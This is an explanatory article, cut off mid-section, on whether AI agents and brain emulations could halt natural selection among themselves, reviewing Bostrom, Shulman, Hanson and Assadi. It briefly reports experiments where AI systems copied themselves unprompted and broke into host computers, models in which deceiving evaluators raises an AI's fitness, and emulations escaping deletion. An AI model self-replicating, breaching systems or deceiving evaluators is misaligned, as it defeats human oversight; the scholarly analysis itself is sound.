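# Could foresighted AI agents agree to stop natural selection among themselves?

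## What it would mean to suspend natural selection

In natural selection, heritable traits spread through a population because their bearers leave more descendants than others do. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace described the process in 1858 for plants and animals, which cannot foresee its effects. An AI agent, meaning a program that pursues goals over many steps with little supervision, could learn evolutionary theory, predict which traits competition will favor among agents like itself, and object to the result. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have asked whether such agents, or human minds running as software, could stop the process.

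### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known statement of what selection requires. In his 1978 wording, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). These conditions do not include genes or life. When all three hold, a population usually shifts toward the variants that multiply faster, and "Darwinian dynamics" is a general name for that shift.

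The word "usually" allows for some known exceptions. If two variants leave equal numbers of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the population will still change. The philosopher Samir Okasha has pointed out a subtler exception, which arises when the parents with many offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them. For example, a program that launches a million successors unlike itself passes on very little.

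Software could meet the conditions for natural selection quickly. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, observes that a copy of a digital mind is identical to the original and needs no childhood, so a population of digital minds could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single program would have more than a billion copies after thirty days. Heredity is also stronger than in animals, because a copied program keeps whatever the original learned. Variation need not be accidental, either. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evolution: Darwinian, where selection acts among existing models or agents; Lamarckian, where later models inherit learned improvements; and agent-directed, where the agents themselves decide where to search for improvements.

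Scholars disagree about how close present AI systems are to evolving by natural selection. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of "evolvable AI". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explained that such AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. The three researchers distinguished "breeder" settings, in which people choose what to reward and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, in which selection arises without anyone's control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models broke into host computers to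 do so. They granted that evolution had not produced this behaviour. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but want regulators to have a measurable line between them.

The two camps disagree more about timing than about the danger. Boudry and Simon Friederich concede in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

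### Malthusian competition

Natural selection can operate in a rich population or a poor one. People fear it among digital minds because it might operate in a very poor one. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a population able to outgrow its economy will end up with wages close to subsistence. In Malthusian competition, a population grows until each member has only what it needs to survive.

For two centuries the prediction has failed, since output has grown faster than population. Bostrom's explanation is that people want fewer children than they could support, and that human bodies take a long time to make and mature. The physical limit would not apply to digital minds, and selection would remove the other, because minds that wanted many copies would soon outnumber those that did not. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a reason the prediction could still come true that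 does not depend on copying. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then reduce it, making the modern era a temporary exception.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how a market could select among emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. Suppose an emulation earns $10 an hour and the hardware to run it rents for $1. Running another copy makes a profit of $9 an hour, so many people will do it. Each new copy pushes wages down and bids up the rent on hardware, until an emulation earns only enough to cover its running costs. A lineage with even a modest edge in productivity can then outbid the others for hardware, leaving them unable to pay for the hardware they need to exist. Building chips faster would only delay this, because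 emulations can be copied in moments while a chip factory takes years to build.

Robin Hanson, the economist who did most to develop this picture, made its consequence for values central from the beginning. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he expected cheap replication to make the Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again, with wages falling and minds coming to value life even when it was hard or short. He also expected total wealth to rise. A welfare state would not solve the problem of low wages because, as Bostrom notes, a guaranteed income for every copy would bankrupt any government that allowed unlimited copying. Biological workers would not be exempt either. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that human pay could also fall, because essential inputs that investment cannot quickly expand would drag down the value of labour.

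Under such pressure, anything an agent does that does not help it multiply puts it at a disadvantage. Bostrom calls an agent "eudaemonic" if it spends resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as friendship, play or art. If its rivals spend less on these things, it must do the same or fall behind. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each agent gives up something it values to stay competitive and all end up worse off.

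### How a small difference in growth compounds

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives the standard rule for how a variant's share of the population changes. The new share equals the old share multiplied by the variant's fitness, meaning its rate of reproduction, and divided by the average fitness of the population. With only two variants, the average cancels out, and the odds (one share divided by the other) are multiplied each period by the ratio of the two fitnesses.

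Suppose one bloc of agents spends part of its income on things it enjoys and grows 3% a year, while a rival bloc reinvests everything and grows 4%. If the first bloc starts with 90% of all resources, the two are level after about 227 years, and the first bloc's share falls to 10% after about 455. The ratio of the first bloc's resources to its rival's starts at 9 to 1, and the logarithm of that ratio falls by ln(1.04/1.03), or about 0.00966, each year. To reach 1 to 9, the ratio must shrink by a factor of 81, which takes ln 81 / 0.00966 ≈ 4.394 / 0.00966 ≈ 455 years.

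| Slower bloc | Faster bloc | Time for the slower bloc to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| grows 3% a year | grows 4% a year | 455 years |
| grows 3% a year | grows 3.001% a year | about 450,000 years |
| doubles every 4 weeks | doubles every 3 weeks | 76 weeks |
| doubles every 4 weeks | doubles every 3.96 weeks | about 48 years |

Shulman, following Hanson, thinks an economy of emulations might double every few weeks or less. The third row of the table has nearly the same proportional gap as the first, but at that pace the time falls from 500 years to a year and a half. Even a 1% advantage would have its full effect within a human lifetime.

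The slower bloc in the first row still grows roughly 690,000-fold over 455 years at 3%, if there are enough resources. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". An agent may lose what it holds and die out, or it may keep everything while its share of the total shrinks. He counts the second case as a disaster too, because the fast growers take up space, sunlight and matter that someone could have used for something better. Readers who care only that good lives continue somewhere will find it less alarming. The difference between the two cases narrows once all resources are claimed, because one bloc can then grow only at another's expense.

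### Three things "suspending selection" could mean

Harris's paper also derives the Price equation, a general bookkeeping rule that the theorist George Price published in 1972. For any trait z, say the fraction of income that an agent spends on things worth having:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change in z between parent and offspring

Here f is an agent's fitness, f̄ is the average fitness, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agents with more of the trait multiply faster and negative when they multiply more slowly. The worry about digital minds is that the covariance for this trait is negative. There are three ways to deal with this, and writers do not always say which they mean.

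One way to suspend selection is to remove variation. If every agent spends the same fraction, that trait cannot covary with reproductive success. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes and repeated checks could reduce copying errors to almost nothing. He doubts that this would be enough, because agents also change by learning, enhancing themselves and combining modules from different minds, and a society that banned all of this would stagnate. The starting population would probably include some fast-multiplying variants anyway.

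Another is to change the fitness function, the rule set by nature or institutions that determines which variants multiply. A government that taxed pure growth and subsidised eudaemonic agents could turn the covariance positive. Selection would continue, but in a direction the agents liked. Hanson objects in *On Evolved Values* that agents living under a government that rules on reproduction will evolve to win its favour. Harris models a precise version of this problem. If deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, evolution selects for both ability and deception. He suggests tying reproduction to an objective test, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, but such a test is harder to devise for friendship than for arithmetic.

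The remaining way is to shrink the differences in growth until they hardly matter, without changing the variants or which of them are rewarded. A cap on everyone's reproduction would do this. What Assadi calls strong defensive advantage, a state of technology in which holding resources is much easier than seizing them, would do it in part. Slow growers could then keep what they had and ignore their competitors, although they might still lose the race for unclaimed resources. How small the differences must be depends on the time horizon. With a gap of a thousandth of a percentage point, the slower bloc has about 450,000 years, which is long enough for most purposes but short for a civilization that hopes to last as long as the stars.

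None of the three affects the last term of the equation. Values can change between parent and offspring without competition, and unintended change of this sort, known as value drift, needs a separate remedy. Stable values also don't show that selection has stopped, because selection can keep a population from changing. Darwin used selection to explain why some plant species keep two forms of flower indefinitely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

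### Races that everyone regrets and contests that someone wants

Suppose two agents are settling a new region of space. If both travel slowly, each ends up with 50 units of resources to use as it likes. If both hurry, they burn most of the resources as fuel and end up with 20 each. If only one hurries, it gets 70 and the other gets 10. Whatever the other does, each agent gets more by hurrying, so both hurry, even though both would prefer that they had both travelled slowly.

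An enforceable agreement fixes this, and the agents don't need to share any values to sign it. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian facing an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both want resources left over at the end, so both have reason to slow down together. Carlsmith calls such cases negative-sum dynamics and is fairly optimistic about them, because no party wants the waste.

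Suppose one of the agents instead has "locust-like" values, Carlsmith's term for valuing growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Mutual restraint would require it to give up its goal in return for something it has no use for, however the treaty is worded. The others can outgrow it, contain it or prevent anyone from creating it, but all of these rely on power rather than on its consent. The others may still need an agreement among themselves to do them.

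Carlsmith complains that discussions of competition often confuse the two situations. The difference matters here because proof that agents can keep promises would do much to end a race that all of them regret, but would not change the mind of an agent that likes racing. A real population might well have both problems. Even where every agent would gain from restraint, each may leave the work of maintaining it to the others, so the agreement has to be enforceable.

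### What foresight changes

Natural selection works on whatever variants arise, and responds only to reproduction that has already happened. An agent with foresight can act earlier, because it can predict which traits competition will reward before they spread. It can also choose its successors. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, could preserve complicated values through digital error correction, and might be reset to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Finally, an agent with foresight can bargain with other agents over rules that would leave all of them better off.

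It is hard to tell from existing theory how much these abilities achieve. Harris models AIs that design their own descendants while humans allocate computing resources among them. In that model, fitness need not rise over time and can even fall toward zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself, the population ends up concentrated at the highest fitness it can reach. This result seems to count against escaping selection through clever design, but it cannot settle what bargaining agents would achieve, because the programs in the model do not communicate or adjust their designs in response to what other AIs do.

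Without a way to enforce agreements, foresight could also make matters worse. Bostrom points out that a power may cut its eudaemonic spending as soon as it expects that spending to doom it, before any rival has overtaken it. Losses that blind selection would have taken generations to cause then happen immediately. Foresight also has limits, since Assadi doubts that anyone will know enough about distant consequences to choose a future.

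Writers on this question have reached four different conclusions. Bostrom holds that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because competition between separate powers would undo any controls that one of them set up internally. Shulman argues that many groups of copied minds could restrain competition by agreement, with joint inspection teams to catch cheats. The strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith traces to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and later use what they gain for their own aims. If it holds, far-sighted agents would keep their values without an agreement. Hanson expects selection to return unless a civilization-wide government nearly halts change, and he thinks preventing selection that way is not worth the resulting decay.

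## The view that only a single world order can control evolution

In his case for a singleton, Bostrom asks what anyone could do if competition would, by default, destroy what people value. He sees no strong reason to assume that it would or that it wouldn't. But he disputes the comfortable belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good, as it did from simple replicators to language and science. He thinks this record is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if life died out on 99.9% of inhabited planets before intelligent observers evolved, all the observers who did evolve would look back on a history of success. He also argues that even if past progress was inevitable, the trend could still change.

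### The mindless outsourcers, and all work and no fun

In the first of Bostrom's two dystopias, engineers learn to isolate the modules of an emulated mind and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules built to a common standard work together better, so the market favours standardisation. An emulation can then buy arithmetic from a specialist firm, later language, and finally decisions about its own life. Emulations that keep doing everything for themselves cost more to run, and eventually there may be no niche for human-like minds. The economy could be rich and inventive but contain nobody conscious. Bostrom does not object to machine minds as such, since he thinks they could matter as much as biological ones. The scenario assumes that a mind with the full human set of abilities is not the most efficient unit. He grants that it might be, but sees no reason to count on it.

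In the second dystopia, the workers stay conscious, but only constant drudgery is rewarded. Humour, love, games and friendship helped human ancestors reproduce, but they may not help a copied mind in a different economy.

Bostrom doubts that art and play would last as signals of quality that are hard to fake. An evolutionary biologist might disagree, because useless display is common in nature. A peacock's tail, for example, survives because only a fit bird can sustain one. But mate choice drives many of these displays, and copied minds don't mate. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also supply the same information using fewer resources. Some wasteful displays also aren't worth having, such as the ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth.

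### Why prevention fails

If the default is bad, Bostrom sees only two remedies: prevent the unwanted variants from arising, or change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents do well. He calls the first a non-starter, partly because minds change as they learn and enhance themselves. Also, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. Prevention would require such people to disappear from the population, and Bostrom knows of no practical and ethical way to achieve this. He still accepts prevention as a supplement, for instance through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

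The point about people alive today depends on the first population being human volunteers who upload themselves, as Bostrom imagined. If a handful of developers built every agent instead, the first population could be far more uniform, and only the problem with learning and enhancement would remain.

### Taxing growth and subsidising what is worth having

The remaining option is to change the fitness function. Laws and institutions already affect who thrives, so Bostrom does not regard adjusting them as propping up the unfit. He would rather tax outsourcing than ban it, because it is often the most efficient way to get work done. He would also subsidise eudaemonic minds, with rates high enough to keep them flourishing. He does not want to remake every niche, because only agents that shrink the room available to eudaemonic life are a threat. Property-owning robots that feel nothing, for example,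 might increase total wealth so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more resources in absolute terms, despite holding a smaller share.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would be enough without a subsidy, though an economist might argue that people who value such a life can pay for it themselves.

The first is theft, because property rights may fail through a coup, a long series of small raids, or lobbying for unfair laws. Both sides could steal, but the more productive side would probably steal more. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what someone already owns, and the fast growers would reach unclaimed space first.

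The second is that values drift. If eudaemonic agents occasionally turn into growth-seekers, or have offspring that do, an equal number must change in the other direction to make up for the loss. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" as a partial defence. Before changing itself, an agent would give trusted friends, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if they judged that its earlier self would have rejected it.

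The third is free riding. Suppose a million agents all want eudaemonic life to exist in the far future, and each $100 given to a conservation fund is worth a tenth of a cent to each agent (the figures are invented). If they all give $100, each gets $1,000 in value. But each agent gets only a tenth of a cent in value from its own gift, so none of them gives.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Free riding arises only if agents care that such lives exist somewhere, and not just about living them themselves. Leaking values would be almost as much of a problem under a world government as in a market, because officials and voters change too. Theft and the race for unclaimed resources are the strongest reasons for enforcement, but they don't by themselves show that a single body must do the enforcing.

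### Selection reappears one level up

The argument for a single world body rests on what happens when only part of the world adopts the policy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that eudaemonic agents own half of a country's resources and grow 3% a year, while agents that reinvest everything own the other half and grow 4%. The government takes an eighth of the second group's growth and gives it to the first. Both groups now grow 3.5% a year and keep equal shares, so selection between them has stopped inside the country.

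A rival country contains only reinvesting agents and grows 4% a year, while the first country grows 3.5%. If the two start with equal resources, the first country's share of their combined resources falls to 10% after ln 9 / ln(1.04/1.035) ≈ 456 years. In the Price equation, the covariance between eudaemonic spending and growth is now zero within the first country but still negative between countries. Bostrom describes this as selection reemerging "at a higher level". A federation of ten such countries would face the same problem with an eleventh country outside it. This competition ends only when no one is left outside the agreement, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

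He makes an exception for policies that also maximise a power's total output, because the power loses nothing by adopting them. For example, if rest made workers more productive, no world order would be needed to protect it.

The restrained country's slower growth would cost it what it already has only if its rival could turn greater wealth into conquest or pressure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is extortion. A callous group can credibly threaten to destroy many lives, including its own members', but a group that values those lives cannot, so better technology for blackmail would favour callous groups. If the rival has no effective means of conquest or pressure, the restrained country keeps what it has while its share of the world's wealth shrinks.

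### How foresight can hasten the loss

Suppose the rival can conquer once it is twice as rich. At these growth rates that takes about 144 years, and under blind selection, nothing would happen to the restrained country until then. But a government that can calculate this will not wait, because every year of slower growth leaves its economy permanently about half a percent smaller than it could have been. It therefore has a reason to scrap the subsidy from the first year. The early surrender that Bostrom warns of could therefore happen without any attack or threat.

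This reasoning applies to powers that put survival first. A power that cared mostly about the present could keep its festivals, accept a slow decline and enjoy 144 good years. A power might also cut back temporarily, planning to resume once it was safe, but if that time never comes, it will never resume. The same forecast would also give the two countries a reason to negotiate, at least if the rival's agents also want some leisure. Bostrom thinks the danger of early surrender strengthens the case for establishing a common authority before the race begins.

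### How much the word "singleton" covers

Bostrom's idea of a single world order is much broader than a world state. His 2004 list includes a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) adds the case in which all advanced cultures come to hold basically the same values. It also explains how a moral code could spread. Its followers favor other followers, so once there are enough of them and they can monitor one another well enough, outsiders do better by joining.

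A singleton must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

That last property could make the thesis empty. Controlling evolution is a global coordination problem, so if "singleton" means whatever can solve such problems, then "only a singleton could control evolution" comes close to saying that only something able to control evolution could control it. The difficulty goes back to the beginnings of the idea, when Bostrom (1998) admitted in an email, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, that he was still looking for a good definition. He also said that a wasteful Darwinian race to colonize space was incompatible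 with a singleton because it would be globally inefficient. On that reading, a world order that failed to stop the race would not count as a singleton.

Bostrom's thesis is still more than a definition. It excludes local solutions, and it requires the arrangement to last and to have no outside competitors. It may also be false if defence is strong enough. In a world of many independent powers, each might defend itself so easily that it could live as it liked without any common rule. That world would have no single agency, even in a loose sense, yet competition would not dictate anyone's way of life. Bostrom's thesis can accommodate the extreme case where the powers are too far apart to affect one another, because he allows many singletons to coexist under that condition, but it cannot accommodate powers that are within reach of each other and simply hard to conquer.

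Because the definition of a singleton is so broad, the argument does not favor a world state over a treaty. An alliance that holds would meet the definition just as well. Shulman's groups of copied minds, with their joint inspection teams, might count as a singleton if their agreement covered everyone.

A singleton would not necessarily stop natural selection. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, pointed out that it would have the power to change the fitness function but might choose to keep a "tooth-and-claw" ecology inside its borders. It could also use its power badly, and there would be no neighbouring states to intervene, set a better example or take in citizens who wanted to leave. In 2005, Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, citing the long growth of political units from bands to nation states and beyond.

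### The control has to last

Suspending selection for a century does little good if it resumes afterwards. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly concludes that people can establish alignment, meaning AI behaviour that benefits them, but that selection can undo it once human control ends. The paper also finds that the human behaviour needed to sustain alignment may not survive natural selection. Even privately rewarding those who take part sustains the behaviour only if enough people are already doing so. A singleton could have the same weakness if those who enforce its rules do worse than those who leave enforcement to others.

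A singleton is harder to make permanent across large distances. Bostrom proposes that it should send out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of those laws would require colonists to pass this desire on to any successors, and another would tighten the checks on successors as technology improved. The chance of defection would then approach zero over time. The singleton could delay expansion until the necessary technology existed.

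If one defection is fatal, the risk of defection in each generation must fall quickly enough for the sum of the risks to stay finite. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The risk approaches zero, but so does the chance of getting through n generations without a defection, which is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on, the chance of never having a defection is one half. A singleton that could catch and suppress an occasional defector would have an easier task.

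### Bostrom's detour through war

Bostrom considers how eudaemonic agents might survive even if nobody sets up a singleton in advance. Suppose a general war for resources breaks out. Ecologists expect the less efficient of two organisms competing for one niche to die out, but advanced agents, unlike plants and animals, could negotiate and form alliances. There is no reason for the sides to divide neatly into those who value play and those who value only growth.

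Unlike human allies, these agents might also be able to bind themselves permanently, by controlling their own motivations to make a commitment last and using mind-scanning to verify it. Rival coalitions would then compete for the support of uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents would strike good bargains with the coalition that eventually won. Their allies would be unable to turn on them after the victory, so they could live as they pleased in lasting security.

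Bostrom calls this a detour because it wastes lives and wealth, and it depends on nobody using a weapon that kills everyone. The victorious alliance would also be a singleton by his definition, so he recommends forming a singleton directly.

In this scenario, less efficient agents could survive open conflict if they still had something to offer when the bidding began, which gives them a reason to bargain early. But if agents can make permanent commitments during a war, they can presumably make them before one. The technology that saves eudaemonic agents here would then also let separate powers sign a binding treaty in peacetime, without a conqueror or a world state. How much Bostrom disagrees with people who expect agreement to work therefore depends mainly on whether such commitments are possible.

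### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi builds on Bostrom's account of the singleton and distinguishes some things that it treats as one. He describes what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Probably few of them would have chosen that outcome, and with Stone Age technology nobody could have prevented it for the species as a whole.

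Any of three conditions could, in principle, prevent a repetition:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers restrain one another without a government above them. Assadi borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. Anyone who cheated was in somebody else's place, so the fishers could do the policing themselves.
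- Strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its competitors. Farmers could not displace the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, before ships could reach them.

The first two are not sharply distinct. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or several between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation loosely joined its members. A world confederation of that kind would be just as hard to classify. Bostrom would call either arrangement a singleton if it worked. His argument leaves out only the Andaman case.

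None of the three guarantees success. A world government might not last, or might fail to control its own members. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi recalled Ostrom's complaint that appealing to a government to solve the commitment problem doesn't explain how the government commits itself. Defence does not settle the race for unclaimed resources, because agents obsessed with grabbing stars could end up with most of them even where violence is impossible. Success on one planet may be temporary, because the problem returns whenever two civilizations meet.

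### A lower bound on an unchosen future

Assadi claims that if all three conditions are missing, nothing can prevent an evolutionary future. Its probability must then be at least as high as the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

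Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%. The second and third chances have to be conditional because the conditions are not independent. For example, deep mistrust between the great powers might prevent both a world government and a treaty. Using the unconditional chance of a treaty would then make the bound too low.

The estimate also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control long enough for competition to take effect. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, the bound falls to 0.21 × 0.9 = 0.189.

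In the interview, Assadi put his own bound at roughly one tenth. His host had expected a higher figure, since an evolutionary future can look like the default. Assadi replied that people who see it that way probably expect a world government to do a poor job of controlling evolution, a view he finds plausible. The bound doesn't count such failures. With the invented bound of 21%, and a hypothetical 30% chance that control fails even when at least one condition holds, the full probability is 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.3 ≈ 0.45, more than twice the 21% bound.

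Assadi concludes only that to be very confident that humanity will choose its future, one must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. A person can reach that confidence without being sure of any single condition. Someone who gives each condition a 79% chance of holding, even when the earlier ones have failed, gets a lower bound of 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.21, or just under 1%, on the probability that humanity will not choose its future. This is no reason to dismiss the danger, because the probability could be much higher than the bound.

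The inequality also depends on what counts as an evolutionary future. Assadi's paper requires such a future to differ significantly from what the world's leading actors would have chosen. But competition might by luck produce something they would have liked, so all three conditions could be absent without an evolutionary future resulting. In the interview, Assadi said he was more concerned with whether anyone could choose the outcome than with whether it was worth choosing. If an evolutionary future is defined as one that nobody could choose, the inequality holds, but the number is less frightening because it includes futures that people would have welcomed.

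Assadi does not recommend a world government, because without an outside world for comparison, a tyranny might never face evidence that life could be better. Strong defence depends largely on what technology allows, so people can do little to bring it about. He is more hopeful about helping powers to cooperate, for example through money held in escrow against broken promises, because that would also reduce the risk of war.

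## The view that many AI agents can do it by agreement

Shulman shares Bostrom's fear of unrestrained competition among copied minds, but he expects that competition to produce groups unusually able to stop it. These groups, which he calls superorganisms, consist of related minds that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. His 2010 paper is about emulations, but in a seminar that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he made the same argument for any intelligent software that is easy to copy.

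### Copies that hold back from copying

Superorganisms would do well in a market because they can use copies in ways other minds would resist. A worker's output varies with tiredness and boredom. An emulation's owner could save it at its best, run a fresh copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An emulation that feared deletion would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion because other copies would keep working towards what it cared about.

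Shulman doesn't think such minds would be hard to find. Some people would regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, and others would accept it as a soldier accepts death for a country. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would want them to be loyal to each other. If it were about to split in two and cared equally about both successors, it would do best if each cared about the other.

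The same loyalty lets a group limit its own numbers. In an invented example, a lineage's copies earn $10 an hour when they are scarce, the wage falls by a dollar for every thousand copies, and hardware rents for $1 an hour. If each copy multiplies for its own benefit, copying continues until there are 9,000 copies, the wage is $1 and nobody makes a profit. If the lineage stops at 4,500 copies, the wage is $5.50 and the lineage makes a profit of $20,250 an hour, which it can spend on research or anything else it values. Shulman argues that a superorganism could keep to that limit without the patents and courts that self-interested copies would need.

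This restraint lasts only while the lineage has a monopoly on its kind of work. Once a rival offers equally good minds, any lineage that holds back loses profit to the rival, and competition pushes both toward subsistence. Shared values would stop selection within each lineage but not between lineages, which is the problem Bostrom found with countries, so the lineages need a treaty.

### Inspectors who forget

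A treaty needs inspectors whom every side can trust. Before appointing an emulation as an inspector, its makers could examine its software and put copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged temptations. If it passed, they would save it and use copies made from that file as inspectors. Each copy would start with the tested motives, work for a short time, and be replaced by a fresh copy before experience could change its loyalties.

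Shulman imagines two mutually distrustful states, each with a government made up of copies from a different superorganism. They want to restrict a dangerous technology, though the method would work equally well for a limit on copying. It has several parts:

- Each side contributes copies to a joint monitoring team. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering.
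- All the parties inspect the sensory feeds that enter the program, so that nobody can show the team a false picture.
- The team observes and tests everyone in both territories.
- Each member of the team has an independent way to alert the world to a violation. Messages must be short and public, which makes it hard to hide secrets in them.
- The team regularly returns to its saved state and forgets what it has seen.

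The forgetting matters because inspectors normally learn where a country is vulnerable. A state can let them go anywhere if they cannot take that knowledge home. Copying also makes inspectors cheap enough to assign one to every resident. Shulman acknowledges that such inspectors could enforce either a liberal constitution or an appalling and permanent tyranny.

More superorganisms could join in the same way, and Shulman accepts that the result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It would not need a ruler, because every party would have its own inspectors on the teams and its own way to raise the alarm.

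Shulman worries most about the period before any treaty is signed. Until then, competition for hardware will push every lineage to try alterations that raise output but risk insanity or changed values. By the time the superorganisms could make a treaty, they might no longer have any values that humans would want it to protect. He therefore recommends carefully selecting and testing the earliest emulations, so that the groups that eventually negotiate start with benevolent motives.

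### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson first objects to the idea that evolution leads to ever larger groups with common values. In nature and in human organisations, values are better integrated on small scales than on large ones. A brain has more unified aims than a species, and a firm more than a nation. As Hanson reads him, Shulman assumes that a mind's values would fit in a small file that any number of minds could load. Hanson doubts that values separate so cleanly from the rest of a large mind. As the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

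He adds that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Two rescuers who both want only to find a lost child may search the same valley. Simulations that Anthropic ran in 2026 support him. Agents built software together, and Anthropic measured the fraction of their proposed changes that ended up in the common code. This fraction fell as the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, steeply for the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Only Sonnet 5 both kept the fraction high and had agents that shared code with one another. Agents that run on the same model and work on the same project presumably have very similar aims, yet much of their work went unused. Sonnet 5's better result suggests that developers can improve how well agents coordinate.

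Returning every copy to one saved state also has a drawback. Copies in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they learn in a single mind. A group that keeps only one version must choose whichever does best on average, and that version may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson expects less innovation as a result. He also thinks that pushing for greater loyalty would make minds worse in some other way, perhaps less agile, because genetic and cultural evolution have already been adapting people to work in loyal teams for a long time.

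Finally, Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its expenses. Accepting such a deal requires much less than devotion to a collective. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway to protect them from outsiders, so applying the same rules among their own members would take little extra effort. He grants that workers trained for the same range of tasks would probably all be copies of one emulation and would coordinate a bit better as a result, but he sees no reason why this should extend to a whole civilization.

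### What survives on each side

Hanson's objections mainly weaken the prediction that superorganisms would take over the economy. In work that changes quickly, a lineage that discards what its copies learn could easily lose to a firm that keeps its specialists.

They are less of a problem for the treaty. Its parties don't need to share values. Each needs its inspectors to stay loyal to it only while they do one narrow job for a short time, and a loss of innovation matters less in that job. It still matters somewhat, because an inspector saved ten years ago might not recognise a method of cheating invented last month. The parties would have to keep retraining their inspectors and repeat the loyalty tests each time.

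Hanson's alternative also would not suspend selection, as a treaty is meant to. Property rights and contracts prevent theft and make trade possible, but they don't limit how many agents there are. His own example is farmers who faced starvation if their land yielded too little, and who often lost out to more efficient farmers, which is an orderly form of Malthusian competition. A contract could cap the number of copies, but a firm that signed it would lose business to any firm that didn't. The cap would have to cover everyone who could enter the market, and someone would have to check that they complied, so the contract would become something like Shulman's treaty. Hanson would not see this as a defect, since he doubts that stopping selection is worth the drawbacks.

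Shulman later described a version of the idea that does not require self-sacrificing minds. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI systems could be more transparent than people, so parties could verify to one another that a system works in a particular way. He said that advanced AI might improve agreements between companies and between countries, among other things.

### Competition as a source of cooperation

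Shulman and Bostrom want to restrain competition because they expect it to destroy what people value. The AI researcher Beren Millidge questions that expectation in a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* and again as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026).

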